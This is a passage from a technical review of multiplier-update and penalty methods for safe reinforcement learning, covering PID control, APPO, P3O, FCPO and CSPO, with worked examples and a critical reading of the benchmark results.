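where α is the learning rate of λ. Differentiating the first equation gives

θ″ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)θ′ − λ′∇g,

and substituting αg for λ′ gives

θ″ + Aθ′ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The last term acts as a spring that pulls the parameters towards g = 0. The middle term acts as friction, with its strength set by the damping matrix A, which is the curvature of the penalised objective. The energy of the system, ½|θ′|² + ½αg², changes at the rate −θ′ᵀAθ′. If A is positive definite, so that the objective curves upwards in every direction, the energy decreases and the parameters settle where the constraint holds, as long as they stay bounded. If the curvature is zero, the energy stays constant and the parameters keep oscillating.

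Platt and Barr encountered the second case when they used the method to recover a permutation matrix, a grid with a single 1 in each row and column, from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, so it had no curvature, and the system oscillated without damping until they added a quadratic penalty on g.

The learning rate α appears in the spring term but not in A. Changing it makes the swings faster or slower without adding any friction. Stooke and colleagues add friction by making λ respond to the rate of change of the constraint as well:

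λ′ = αg + βg′.

Integrated over time, the new term is simply βg, a multiple of the present error. By the chain rule, g′ = ∇gᵀθ′, so the substitution now gives

θ″ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)θ′ + αg∇g = 0.

The proportional term adds β∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix. For a movement v of the parameters, the added matrix contributes β(∇gᵀv)², which is never negative, so the term can only remove energy. The contribution is zero for any movement that leaves the cost unchanged. Proportional control therefore damps swings in the cost but does not correct instability among policies of equal cost. It does not move the resting points, because g and g′ are both zero there.

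A derivative term adds γg″ to λ′, and its effect is less clear-cut. It multiplies θ″ by I + γ∇g∇gᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. This acts as extra mass in the direction that changes the cost, which slows the approach to the limit but also weakens the existing friction. A further term depends on how the constraint curves along the path. It makes the controller predictive, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it could also make it unstable.

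### A linear example

The earlier example, where the best solution was a fair coin toss between policy A (cost 40) and policy B (cost 0), shows what this means in discrete steps. Suppose the network changes its probability of choosing A gradually, in proportion to the gap between the two penalised scores. The gap is zero at λ* = 0.2, so each update changes the excess cost x by an amount proportional to λ − λ*:

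x(k+1) = x(k) − b(λ(k) − λ*)

λ(k) = K_P x(k) + I(k)

I(k+1) = I(k) + K_I x(k).

K_P and K_I are the proportional and integral gains, I is now the integral part of λ, and b measures how strongly the policy responds. The model leaves out noise and the rule that λ cannot be negative. Let b = 1 and K_I = 0.1, in suitable units, and start with an excess of 10 and I = λ*:

| Update | Excess cost, K_P = 0 | Excess cost, K_P = 0.5 |
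|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −2.6 |
| 10 | −16.1 | −1.2 |
| 15 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 25.6 | 0.1 |

Under gradient ascent (K_P = 0), the swings grow by about 5% a step. With K_P = 0.5, they shrink by about 23% a step, and the network settles on the fair coin toss that gradient ascent kept passing through.

While the system oscillates, each step multiplies the size of the swings by √(1 − b(K_P − K_I)), so they shrink only if K_P is larger than K_I. The error settles fastest at K_P ≈ 0.63, where it shrinks by about 32% a step. Above that value, the oscillation disappears but the system approaches the limit more slowly. Above about 2.05, the corrections are so strong that the error grows again.

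Stability also depends on whether the algorithm updates the integral before or after computing λ. Updating it first, so that it includes the newest measurement, has the same effect as raising K_P by K_I. In this model, gradient ascent then oscillates with constant amplitude, whereas updating the integral afterwards makes the oscillations grow and is therefore unstable. OmniSafe's documentation gives both orders in different places.

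Curvature in the policy objective also adds damping. Suppose the excess would shrink by a fraction h per step even at λ = λ*, because the frontier bends or because an entropy bonus favours a particular mixture. The factor becomes √(1 − h − b(K_P − K_I)). With h = 0.2, oscillations shrink by about 5% a step even under plain gradient ascent. This is one reason gradient ascent oscillates badly on some tasks and hardly at all on others.

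Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, solved the continuous-time version for one parameter and one constraint. If the objective has curvature h and the constraint has slope a, the behaviour depends on

s = ½[−(h + K_P a²) ± √((h + K_P a²)² − 4a²K_I)].

The curvature h and proportional gain K_P affect s only through the sum h + K_P a², so either can replace the other. If both are zero, s is purely imaginary and the oscillations never decay. With h = 1, a = −1 and K_I = 1, the system is critically damped at K_P = 1, meaning it settles as fast as possible without oscillating. Gradient ascent cannot reach this point because it has K_P = 0.

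All of this assumes that the policy responds gradually. If the agent jumped to the better of A and B at every update, a proportional term would not help. A's cost of 40 would push λ above 0.2 and make the agent switch to B, then B's cost of 0 would push λ below 0.2 and make it switch back. PPO helps prevent this alternation by limiting how much the policy changes in each update.

### The PID update, line by line

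The algorithm sets the integral I and the previous cost to zero at the start, and the designer chooses three non-negative gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. After each batch of experience it does the following:

1. Measure the average episode cost, J_C.
2. Compute the error, Δ = J_C − d.
3. Compute the rise in cost since the last measurement, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_C,prev).
4. Update the integral, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
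5. Set the multiplier, λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
6. Store J_C as the previous cost.

In this version, I is the unweighted sum of errors, and step 5 multiplies it by the gain K_I. The limit at zero in step 4 stops a long stretch of low cost from building up a negative sum, which would delay the response to the next violation. The limit in step 3 makes the derivative term oppose increases in cost but not decreases. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule reduces to gradient ascent.

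Suppose the cost limit is 25, K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.001, K_D = 0.05 and the integral is 500. If the cost has just fallen from 95 to 80, the error is 55, the integral becomes 555, and λ is 2.75 + 0.555, or about 3.3. If the next batch has a cost of 30, the error is 5, the integral becomes 560, and λ drops to 0.81. The PID rule therefore lowers λ before the cost reaches the limit. Gradient ascent with the same K_I would have raised λ from 0.555 to 0.560, because the cost was still above the limit.

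The integral term is still necessary. When the cost equals the limit, the error is zero, so the proportional term is also zero and the integral term has to supply λ*. With proportional control alone, the cost would have to stay above the limit by λ*/K_P to keep λ at λ*.

Measured costs are noisy, and a proportional term passes the noise directly into λ. Stooke and colleagues therefore smooth the error with a moving average that gives 95% of the weight to past values. For the derivative term, they smooth the costs with a 90% weight on past values and compare costs 15 updates apart. They also train separate critics for reward and cost, whereas RCPO used one critic for the penalised reward. A single critic would have to relearn its predictions every time λ changed, and λ can change quickly under PID control.

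### Keeping the update the same size

A large λ makes the policy gradient large, which can destabilise learning. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ:

(J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ) = (1 − u)J_R − uJ_C, with u = λ/(1 + λ).

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ does not change which policy is best, because 1 + λ is positive. At λ = 1 the reward and the cost each get half the weight, and at λ = 9 the cost gets 90%. For a plain gradient step, the division is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by 1 + λ, which has the same form as the inverse-linear rate that Chen and colleagues derived in 2024. Stooke and colleagues also rescaled their gradient-ascent baseline this way, so the rescaling does not explain the differences between the controllers.

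The rescaling does not deal with units. Because λ* grows in proportion to the rewards, the starting value of λ and all three gains have to grow with them to produce the same training run. The balance can also shift within a single run, as the agent gets better at earning reward. The second correction multiplies the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

update direction = (1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, with β = |∇J_R| / |∇J_C|.

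This β is unrelated to the gain in the oscillator equation. At a constrained optimum where the limit binds, ∇J_R = λ*∇J_C, so the ratio of the gradients' lengths is λ*. The controller then only has to bring its own λ to 1, whatever the units. As a result, the product λβ, rather than λ alone, measures how much return an extra unit of permitted cost would add.

Stooke and colleagues tested the correction on the point robot's goal task with a cost limit of 25, K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1, multiplying the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. The cost and return curves were nearly identical across the three runs with the correction, but the runs differed greatly without it. The correction also worked for the Doggo robot on a harder goal task with integral control alone. A variant that compared how far each objective would move the policy's action probabilities worked too, but less uniformly. The main Safety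 Gym experiments did not use the correction.

### The Safety Gym results of 2020

Constraint-controlled PPO combines the PID rule and the 1/(1 + λ) rescaling with PPO. Stooke and colleagues compared it with gradient ascent on four tasks:

| Task | Robot | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | point | 25 |
| CarButton1 | car | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | four-legged | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | four-legged | 200 |

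Unconstrained PPO broke the limit by a wide margin on all four, so the limits did restrict the agent. The experiments varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P set to 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs for each setting.

Gradient ascent on the multiplier oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments tested. On DoggoButton1, with K_I = 0.01 and no proportional term, the cost oscillated around each of four cost limits, including 50, 100 and 150. Setting K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four.

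On DoggoGoal2, raising K_I under gradient ascent made the cost swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the returns fell. The linear model accounts for the smaller, faster swings. For a given initial shortfall in λ, the size and period of the resulting cost swing are both proportional to 1/√K_I, so a hundredfold increase in K_I cuts both to about a tenth. But the noise in each cost measurement enters λ multiplied by K_I, so a high gain makes λ erratic, as happened on DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1. There, PI control with K_I = 0.001 kept λ fairly steady, damped most of the cost swings and kept the returns high.

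Proportional control also made the choice of K_I less critical, so an error of a factor of ten or more did little harm. On DoggoGoal2 it reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1. On all four tasks it lowered the total excess cost over training for K_I below 0.1. Above that value the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

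The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. In two further tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. With derivative control, the cost rose to the new limit more gradually, which would give an operator time to step in.

On DoggoGoal2, PI control reached combinations of high final return and low total violation that gradient ascent did not reach at any K_I. Stooke and colleagues called this a new state of the art for Safety Gym, where the results to beat in 2020 were those of Ray and colleagues. The evidence that PI control beats gradient ascent on these tasks is good, because the baseline was tested over the same range of K_I. It does not show whether PI control beats fixed weights, because no run held λ constant at a positive value. The controller gains may not transfer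 to other code, since the experiments scaled costs down by a factor of ten. Further tests of PI control against gradient ascent followed in 2025 and 2026.

### A weighted average instead of a sum

If the first policy is very unsafe and the limit is tight, the integral grows quickly at the start and takes a long time to come down. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, replaced the sum with a weighted average of past errors:

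I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1.

Each old error loses a fraction w of its influence at every update, so early violations fade. The designer has to choose w as well as the three gains.

Forgetting can keep the cost above the limit. If the error stays constant at Δ, the average settles at Δ instead of continuing to grow, and λ settles at (K_P + K_I)Δ. To hold λ at a positive λ*, the cost must therefore stay above the limit by λ*/(K_P + K_I). The shrinking multiplier of Ding and colleagues has the same bias, which they corrected by training with a stricter limit. The pseudocode for the weighted average differs from the equation because it replaces Δ − I with zero whenever the difference is negative. The integral can then never fall, which would push the cost below the limit.

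Zhang and colleagues compared three controllers on the car's goal task, with a cost limit of 25. Proportional control alone had poor returns, which they attributed to a lasting error of the kind described above. Ordinary PID often exceeded the limit and had erratic returns. The weighted average met the limit and had good returns. But this comparison used only one task, and the agent also drew several candidate actions at each step and took the one with the lowest predicted cost. Its cost critic was also trained to give cautious estimates. These protections may have compensated for the bias, so the result is weak evidence for using the weighted average with PPO.

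### Smoothed PI control and the trouble with momentum

Sohrabi and colleagues dropped the derivative term and built the smoothing into the rule. Their method, νPI, keeps a moving average ξ of the error e and uses it in the proportional term:

ξ_t = νξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν)e_t

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + K_I e_t + K_P(ξ_t − ξ_{t−1}).

Compared with gradient ascent, there are two extra settings, K_P and ν. With ν = 0 the rule is ordinary PI control, and if the two gains are also equal, it is the optimistic update from OPG-PD. Suppose both gains are 0.01, ν is 0 and the last excess was 40:

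| New excess | Change in λ, gradient ascent | Change in λ, PI control |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| 30 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| 15 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| −5 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

PI control reacts more strongly when the violation is growing than when it is shrinking. If the violation has shrunk enough, λ falls even though the cost is still over the limit.

The same analysis explains why momentum, a standard way to speed up the training of neural networks, works badly for multipliers. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next. Sohrabi and colleagues proved that the usual forms are special cases of νPI. For the simplest form, with learning rate α and momentum β, the proportional gain K_P is −αβ/(1 − β)². Positive momentum therefore makes K_P negative, which reduces damping, so λ keeps climbing after the violation has begun to shrink.

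The experiments with νPI used supervised learning tasks, not reinforcement learning. The first task was to train a linear classifier that kept each of 70 training points outside a margin, with one multiplier per point. Gradient ascent, momentum and Adam failed to find the correct multipliers at any step size tested. νPI found them once K_P was at least about 1, and a larger K_P widened the range of K_I that worked. However, every method that did not diverge classified all the points correctly, so the oscillating multipliers did not harm the final model here.

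In the second task, a classifier had to give positive predictions at equal rates to ten demographic groups. Gradient ascent and νPI both cut the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%, but νPI got there faster and had a higher training accuracy, 92.4% against 89%. νPI needed heavy smoothing (ν = 0.99) to do this, because noise made the multipliers unstable at ν = 0. Costs in reinforcement learning are noisy too, so the smoothing in constraint-controlled PPO is probably essential to its results.

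The benefit was clearest in the third task, where an image classifier could use at most 30% of the weights in each layer, and using fewer wasted capacity. The other method in the comparison, dual restarts, resets a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint holds.

| Method | Layer furthest below its limit (points) | Layer furthest above, or closest to, its limit (points) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
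| Gradient ascent | −27.8 | −5.2 | 84.1% |
| Dual restarts | 0.0 | +1.2 | 85.3% |
| νPI, K_P = 8 | −1.7 | +0.1 | 86.2% |

Under gradient ascent, at least one layer kept only about 2% of its weights. νPI brought every layer close to 30% using the same K_P. In a related test with one limit for the whole network, raising K_P steadily reduced the overshoot until the network was slightly over the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues suggest starting with a large K_P, then trying several values of K_I around a learning rate that works for gradient ascent.

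PI control is also closely related to quadratic penalties. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proved that the two are equivalent when there is a single gradient step between multiplier updates, whereas PPO takes several.

### ADRC Lagrangian: a moving target and a disturbance estimate

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses another method from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything the designer cannot model as one disturbance, estimates that disturbance from the measurements and cancels it.

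The first change replaces the fixed target d with a reference r(t) that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to d at a speed set by c_r. Early in training the cost may be far above the limit, and targeting d at once makes λ jump. If the cost starts steady at 80, the limit is 25 and c_r is 0.1, the reference is about 65 after 10 time units, 47 after 20 and 27 after 50. The agent is allowed to exceed the limit during this period.

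The second change is the disturbance estimate. In the version of the model that they use for their stability analysis, the cost C follows C″ = f − λ, where f stands for noise, policy changes and everything else unknown. An observer, a small calculation that runs alongside training, produces an estimate f̂ that approaches f at a rate ω_o. The multiplier is then

λ = k_ap(C − r) + k_ad(C′ − r′) + f̂ − r″.

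If the estimate were exact, f would cancel, and the gap e between cost and reference would obey e″ + k_ad e′ + k_ap e = 0. This is again the equation of a damped oscillator, but the designer now chooses the damping coefficient, k_ad.

Eliminating f̂ from the equations leaves a PID controller that follows the moving reference, with an added −r″ and these gains:

- K_P = k_ap + ω_o k_ad
- K_I = ω_o k_ap
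- K_D = k_ad + ω_o.

The designer sets k_ap, k_ad and c_r, and the algorithm estimates a safe lower bound for ω_o from how the cost changes during training. That estimate is divided by the difference between successive costs, so it can become very large when the cost hardly changes. (The last line of the pseudocode has k_ap instead of k_ad.)

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks (three robots, each doing four jobs), with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. These are four of the results with PPO, averaged over all of training. The violation rate is the share of episodes that cost more than 25.

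| Task | Violation rate: gradient / PID / ADRC | Average cost: gradient / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 90% / 85% / 50% | 84 / 69 / 34 |
| Car, circle | 47% / 53% / 21% | 34 / 31 / 19 |
| Racecar, goal | 81% / 72% / 47% | 54 / 49 / 30 |
| Racecar, push | 58% / 71% / 47% | 36 / 50 / 29 |

ADRC had the lowest cost on all four, but its average cost still exceeded the limit on three. PID did not clearly improve on gradient ascent here, and it was worse on both measures on the racecar's push task.

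The PID baseline used fixed proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01 on every task. With the default k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, and an illustrative ω_o of 1, ADRC is equivalent to a PID controller with gains of 0.11, 0.1 and 1.01. Its integral gain is then ten times the baseline's and its derivative gain about a hundred times, so part of ADRC's advantage may come from stronger gains, which a tuned PID controller could also use. The moving reference also seems to matter, since removing it on the racecar's goal task raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%. Removing the observer gain instead raised the rate to 54%, and PID had a rate of 79%.

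ADRC still needed tuning. On the same task, violation rates varied widely, from 33% to 63% for c_r between 0.05 and 0.25, and were 20%, 33% and 70% for k_ap of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. All of these rates were lower than the untuned PID baseline's.

The violation rate can also make an overcautious policy look good, because a policy whose average cost exactly meets the limit of 25 will usually exceed it in many single episodes. On a speed-limited hopping robot trained with TRPO, PID had an average cost of 24.4 and a violation rate of 39%, while ADRC had 12.0 and 0.9%. Both averages were within the limit, but switching from PID to ADRC lowered the reward from 1,448 to 1,081 with TRPO, and from 1,366 to 1,156 with PPO. On a swimming robot, ADRC lowered the reward with PPO but raised it with TRPO.

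The results were mixed with DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored experience. On the racecar's button task, gradient ascent had a lower violation rate than ADRC, at 76% against 85% with DDPG and 72% against 84% with TD3. The car results for these algorithms are unreliable because the same figures appear under the push task in one table and under the goal task in another, with the labels for gradient ascent and PID swapped.

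## Changing the policy objective: quadratic terms and exact penalties

A controller changes λ between batches. Within a batch, the policy still maximises its return minus a fixed λ times its cost. Other methods add a term to this objective so that the weight on cost can change while the policy learns from a single batch.

### A quadratic term in the excess cost

Write x for the excess cost, J_C − d. If the cost had to equal the limit exactly, the augmented Lagrangian would be

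J_R − λx − (ρ/2)x²,

where ρ > 0 sets the strength of the new term. Its gradient is ∇J_R − (λ + ρx)∇J_C, so the effective weight on cost is λ + ρx. It is above λ when the agent is over the limit and below λ when the agent is under it. At x = 0 the quadratic term and its gradient both vanish, so the term does not move the solution or change λ*.

In the oscillator equation, the quadratic term adds ρ∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix near the limit. Proportional control adds a matrix of the same form, but the two methods differ when the policy takes many gradient steps per batch, as in PPO. A PI controller computes λ once and holds it for the whole batch. The quadratic term uses a running estimate of the new policy's cost,

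J_C(π) ≈ J_C(π_k) + E[A_C]/(1 − γ),

where π_k is the policy that collected the batch. The effective weight therefore starts to fall as soon as the estimated cost does.

A real cost limit is an inequality, and an agent below it should not have to spend the rest of its budget. The standard solution adds a variable p ≥ 0 for the unused budget and requires x + p = 0. Solving for the best p gives an effective weight of

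max(0, λ + ρx).

With a limit of 25, λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the penalty starts when the cost reaches 15. The weight is 0.5 at a cost of 20, 1 at 25 and 1.5 at 30.

On the square-root frontier with a limit of 25, a plain weight of 0.9 led to a cost of about 31. Adding the quadratic term with ρ = 0.1 reduces this to 25.8. With λ = 0, the plain Lagrangian has no penalty, but the quadratic term still limits the best response's cost to 33.6. The multiplier is then set to the effective weight, λ ← max(0, λ + ρx), and the next two best responses have costs of 26.2 and 25.2.

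The quadratic term also breaks ties. Without it, every mixture of policy A (return 10, cost 40) and policy B (return 2, cost 0) in the example has the same penalised score at λ = 0.2. Because the quadratic term applies to the expected cost, adding it makes the fair coin toss score higher than any other mixture.

### APPO

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined the augmented Lagrangian with PPO's clipping and called the result APPO. They proved that the constrained and augmented problems have the same solutions once ρ exceeds some finite value. Near the optimum, the excess cost is about (λ* − λ)/ρ, so doubling ρ halves the effect of an error in λ.

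APPO raises ρ by a constant factor whenever the cost deviates from the limit by more than 1/ρ. This threshold shrinks as ρ grows, and the pseudocode sets no maximum for ρ, so noisy cost measurements could keep pushing it up.

The experiments covered eight tasks. The table gives the return for five of them, with the cost in brackets. P3O uses a fixed penalty.

| Task (limit) | APPO | Gradient ascent | Constraint-controlled PPO | P3O |
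|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, running (20.1) | 4,989 (18.8) | 4,954 (13.7) | 4,990 (16.6) | 4,864 (18.5) |
| Car, circle (3) | 1,263 (2.1) | 1,240 (1.8) | 1,205 (2.1) | 1,055 (1.6) |
| Point, goal (25) | 23.6 (24.3) | 16.2 (22.2) | 11.3 (24.8) | 18.4 (21.8) |
| Car, goal (25) | 28.1 (18.5) | 28.1 (20.2) | 15.5 (24.2) | 20.0 (15.3) |
| Point, buttons (25) | 8.6 (20.4) | 6.6 (17.8) | 2.3 (20.1) | 7.0 (24.5) |

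APPO had the best return within the limit on seven of the eight tasks, counting one tie. Its lead over gradient ascent was often small, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily on the button tasks. APPO's clearest win was on the point robot's goal task.

On a running task, APPO settled at each of three cost limits (60, 103 and 140), while gradient ascent oscillated around all three. Dai and colleagues tuned several methods on the point robot's goal task at a limit of 50, then reused the settings at 25. APPO adapted to the new limit, but the pure penalty methods, including APPO without its multiplier, adapted less well. A quadratic penalty alone, like proportional control alone, leaves the cost above the limit. The excess is λ*/ρ, and λ* normally rises as the limit tightens.

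### A fixed weight that only has to be large enough

The strongest theoretical case for a fixed weight comes from a penalty with a kink at the limit:

J_R − κ max(0, J_C − d).

The penalty is zero below the limit and increases by κ for each unit of cost above it. It is exact, meaning that a finite κ is enough to make the constrained optimum the solution.

The proof is short when the frontier R(c) is concave. Suppose the limit binds. The line with slope λ* through the frontier at d then lies on or above the whole frontier:

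R(c) ≤ R(d) + λ*(c − d).

For a cost of d or less there is no penalty, and the right-hand side is at most R(d). For a cost above d, subtracting the penalty gives

R(c) − κ(c − d) ≤ R(d) − (κ − λ*)(c − d),

which is at most R(d) if κ ≥ λ*. No policy can therefore beat the constrained optimum, which scores exactly R(d). If κ is strictly larger than λ*, every policy over the limit scores less. At κ = λ*, a straight frontier leaves a tie between the optimum and policies over the limit.

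A fixed linear penalty has to equal λ*. The square-root frontier with a limit of 25, where λ* = 1, shows the difference:

| Weight | Linear penalty: cost | Linear penalty: return | Exact penalty: cost | Exact penalty: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

The designer therefore needs only an upper bound on λ*, and any policy with room to spare provides one. If a policy has return R₀ and cost c₀ < d, the line above implies

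λ* ≤ (R(d) − R₀)/(d − c₀).

The best unconstrained return can replace the unknown R(d). In the example with A and B and a limit of 20, this gives (10 − 2)/20 = 0.4, twice the true λ*. Setting κ = 0.4 makes the fair coin toss the only optimal mixture, which no fixed linear weight can do.

### P3O and the price of a large κ

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned the exact penalty into a practical algorithm, P3O. It minimises

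−L_R + κ max(0, L_C),

where L_R is PPO's clipped reward objective and L_C is a clipped estimate of the new policy's excess cost. They proved that the penalty is exact for κ ≥ λ*, although the tie on a straight frontier means that κ should be strictly larger.

The second theorem in the P3O paper gives a reason to avoid a very large penalty factor κ. P3O estimates the new policy's performance in states that the old policy visited, and the worst-case error of this estimate is proportional to κ√δ. δ is the average KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved. If κ is ten times larger, δ must be a hundred times smaller to keep the same bound.

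A large κ also makes the gradient jump at the limit. Suppose λ* = 1 and κ = 20. The objective then rises by 1 per unit of extra cost just below the limit and falls by 19 per unit just above it. With plain gradient steps, one step taken above the limit can undo nineteen steps taken below it.

Noise makes the choice of κ matter again. If the policy changes slowly, it responds to the average penalty, which is κ times the share of batches whose measured cost is over the limit. Training settles when this average equals λ*, so the share must be λ*/κ. Suppose the limit is 25 and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. With κ = 2λ*, half the batches measure over the limit, so the true cost settles at 25. With κ = 20λ*, 5% do, so the cost settles near 17. With κ = 1.1λ*, about 91% do, so it settles near 32. This calculation ignores changes in the slope of the frontier,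 but it shows why a penalty that is exact in theory can still need tuning.

P3O can raise κ by a constant factor at every policy step, up to a maximum, or keep it fixed. When κ is fixed, Zhang and colleagues rescale the advantages to a standard spread so that one κ can suit several tasks. They reported that learning was stable over a wide range of κ and that P3O outperformed PPO-Lagrangian on both return and compliance.

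Other groups report less favourable results for P3O. In the APPO experiments, it stayed within the limit on all eight tasks but earned a higher return than gradient ascent on only three. Its return on the point robot's goal task was 18.4 in those experiments but only 0.8 in the FCPO experiments of 2026. The two groups used different versions of the benchmark, so the scores are not directly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that the settings matter a great deal.

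### FCPO: an exact penalty as a cap on λ

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the exact penalty without its abrupt gradient. Their method, FCPO, uses ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which splits a difficult optimisation into easier parts. A separate variable v stands for the excess cost, and FCPO repeats three steps:

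1. Improve the policy with an effective weight of λ + ρ(x − v) on cost.
2. Choose v to minimise κ max(0, v) + (ρ/2)(x − v + λ/ρ)².
3. Update λ ← λ + ρ(x − v).

The kink now affects only the choice of v, which has a simple formula. Substituting that formula into step 3 gives

λ ← λ + ρx, clipped to the range from 0 to κ.

So κ acts as a cap on an ordinary gradient-ascent multiplier, and any cap comfortably above λ* should give similar results. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. With κ at 5, 10, 20 and 40, the return on HalfCheetah stayed between 3,019 and 3,022 and the cost between 24.0 and 24.8, under a limit of 25. On the two goal tasks, no tested κ brought the cost under the limit, and it ranged from 27.3 to 33.5.

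In the main comparison, FCPO had the highest average return on all eight tasks and met the limit on six. On a swimming robot it scored 147, while none of the other four methods exceeded 45. However, Sun and colleagues used only one random seed for training in this comparison and ten for evaluation, so the spread in their results is little guide to how reliably training works.

They also switched off random action choice for the evaluation, which can change the cost considerably. On the humanoid robot, FCPO's cost was 5.9 in this evaluation but between 23.8 and 25.8 in the tests of κ. The P3O figures for the car's circle task, including the standard deviations, are identical to those for CPO, which looks like a copying error.

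### CSPO: scaling the correction by the cost gradient

The same excess cost can be easy or hard to remove. If the cost changes steeply with the policy's parameters, a small step is enough and a large one overshoots. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, scale the quadratic term to account for this. To first order, the shortest step that removes an excess x is

Δθ = −x∇g/|∇g|²,

where ∇g is the gradient of the cost. CSPO aims for a fraction α of this step, which leads to an effective weight of

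λ + αw max(0, x), with w = 1/(|∇g|² + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For an excess of 10 and α = 0.3, the added weight is about 3 if the gradient has length 1, but only 0.12 if it has length 5. The step formula assumes a learning rate of 1, but the experiments used 0.0003, so in practice α sets the strength of the correction rather than an exact fraction. CSPO also clips and smooths w because the gradient estimates are noisy.

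The extra term and its gradient are zero whenever the policy stays within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues use this to prove that adding the term does not change which points satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. With α = 0 the method becomes PPO-Lagrangian, and with w = 1 it resembles APPO.

They tested CSPO on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Each cell gives the return, the cost and the average number of epochs a run took to get back within the limit after a violation.

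| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Constraint-controlled PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 23.8 / 23.7 / 3.1 | 23.1 / 24.3 / 4.1 | 21.8 / 22.0 / 7.1 | 6.4 / 25.1 / 6.5 |
| Car, goal | 27.1 / 24.0 / 4.2 | 26.0 / 25.0 / 4.4 | 27.7 / 26.8 / 7.2 | 6.2 / 24.6 / 6.1 |
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 / 5.2 | 2,961 / 24.5 / 4.6 | 3,134 / 24.3 / 14.0 | 3,190 / 25.3 / 8.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 / 8.2 | 1,771 / 23.1 / 3.2 | 1,841 / 24.6 / 26.3 | 2,798 / 24.2 / 9.3 |
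| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 / 2.3 | 1,230 / 23.6 / 3.0 | 607 / 22.6 / 20.7 | 1,579 / 21.4 / 9.5 |

CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, and CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every one. APPO also recovered much faster than PPO-Lagrangian on most tasks, and faster than CSPO on three. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the quadratic term itself, and less from scaling it by the gradient.

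The comparison also favours CSPO somewhat, because CSPO used a different α for each type of task (0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for running robots), while APPO used the same ρ for all tasks. On HalfCheetah, constraint-controlled PPO and FOCOPS, a simplified relative of CPO, earned about 40% more reward than CSPO while staying within the limit. CSPO used less than two thirds of the permitted cost on that task.

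The CSPO experiments also varied the multiplier's settings, testing four starting values of λ and four learning rates. PPO-Lagrangian often became too cautious when λ started high, and could violate the limit for long periods or oscillate when it started low. CSPO reached similar final returns for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but starting at 0.1 lowered returns and left some of the cost budget unused. Changing the learning rate mainly affected CSPO's early training, whereas it made PPO-Lagrangian's cost swings larger. The results are presented as learning curves without summary numbers, so the size of CSPO's advantage is hard to judge.

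Starting λ at 0.1 has a surprisingly lasting effect. At the default learning rate of 0.035, the plain rule would reduce λ from 0.1 to zero in a single update if the cost were 10 below the limit. The policy may have become cautious early on and stayed that way, or the difference may be due to chance.

Belouadah and colleagues also compared a fixed α with an adaptive one, set to the excess cost divided by the limit and capped at 1. At a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives α = 0.2, and any cost of 50 or more gives α = 1. Across eight tasks, the adaptive version controlled cost about as well as the fixed one but did not consistently earn more reward than a well-tuned fixed α. It does remove the need to choose α for each task. But because both α and the excess shrink near the limit, it penalises small violations very little.

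### Penalties that start before the limit

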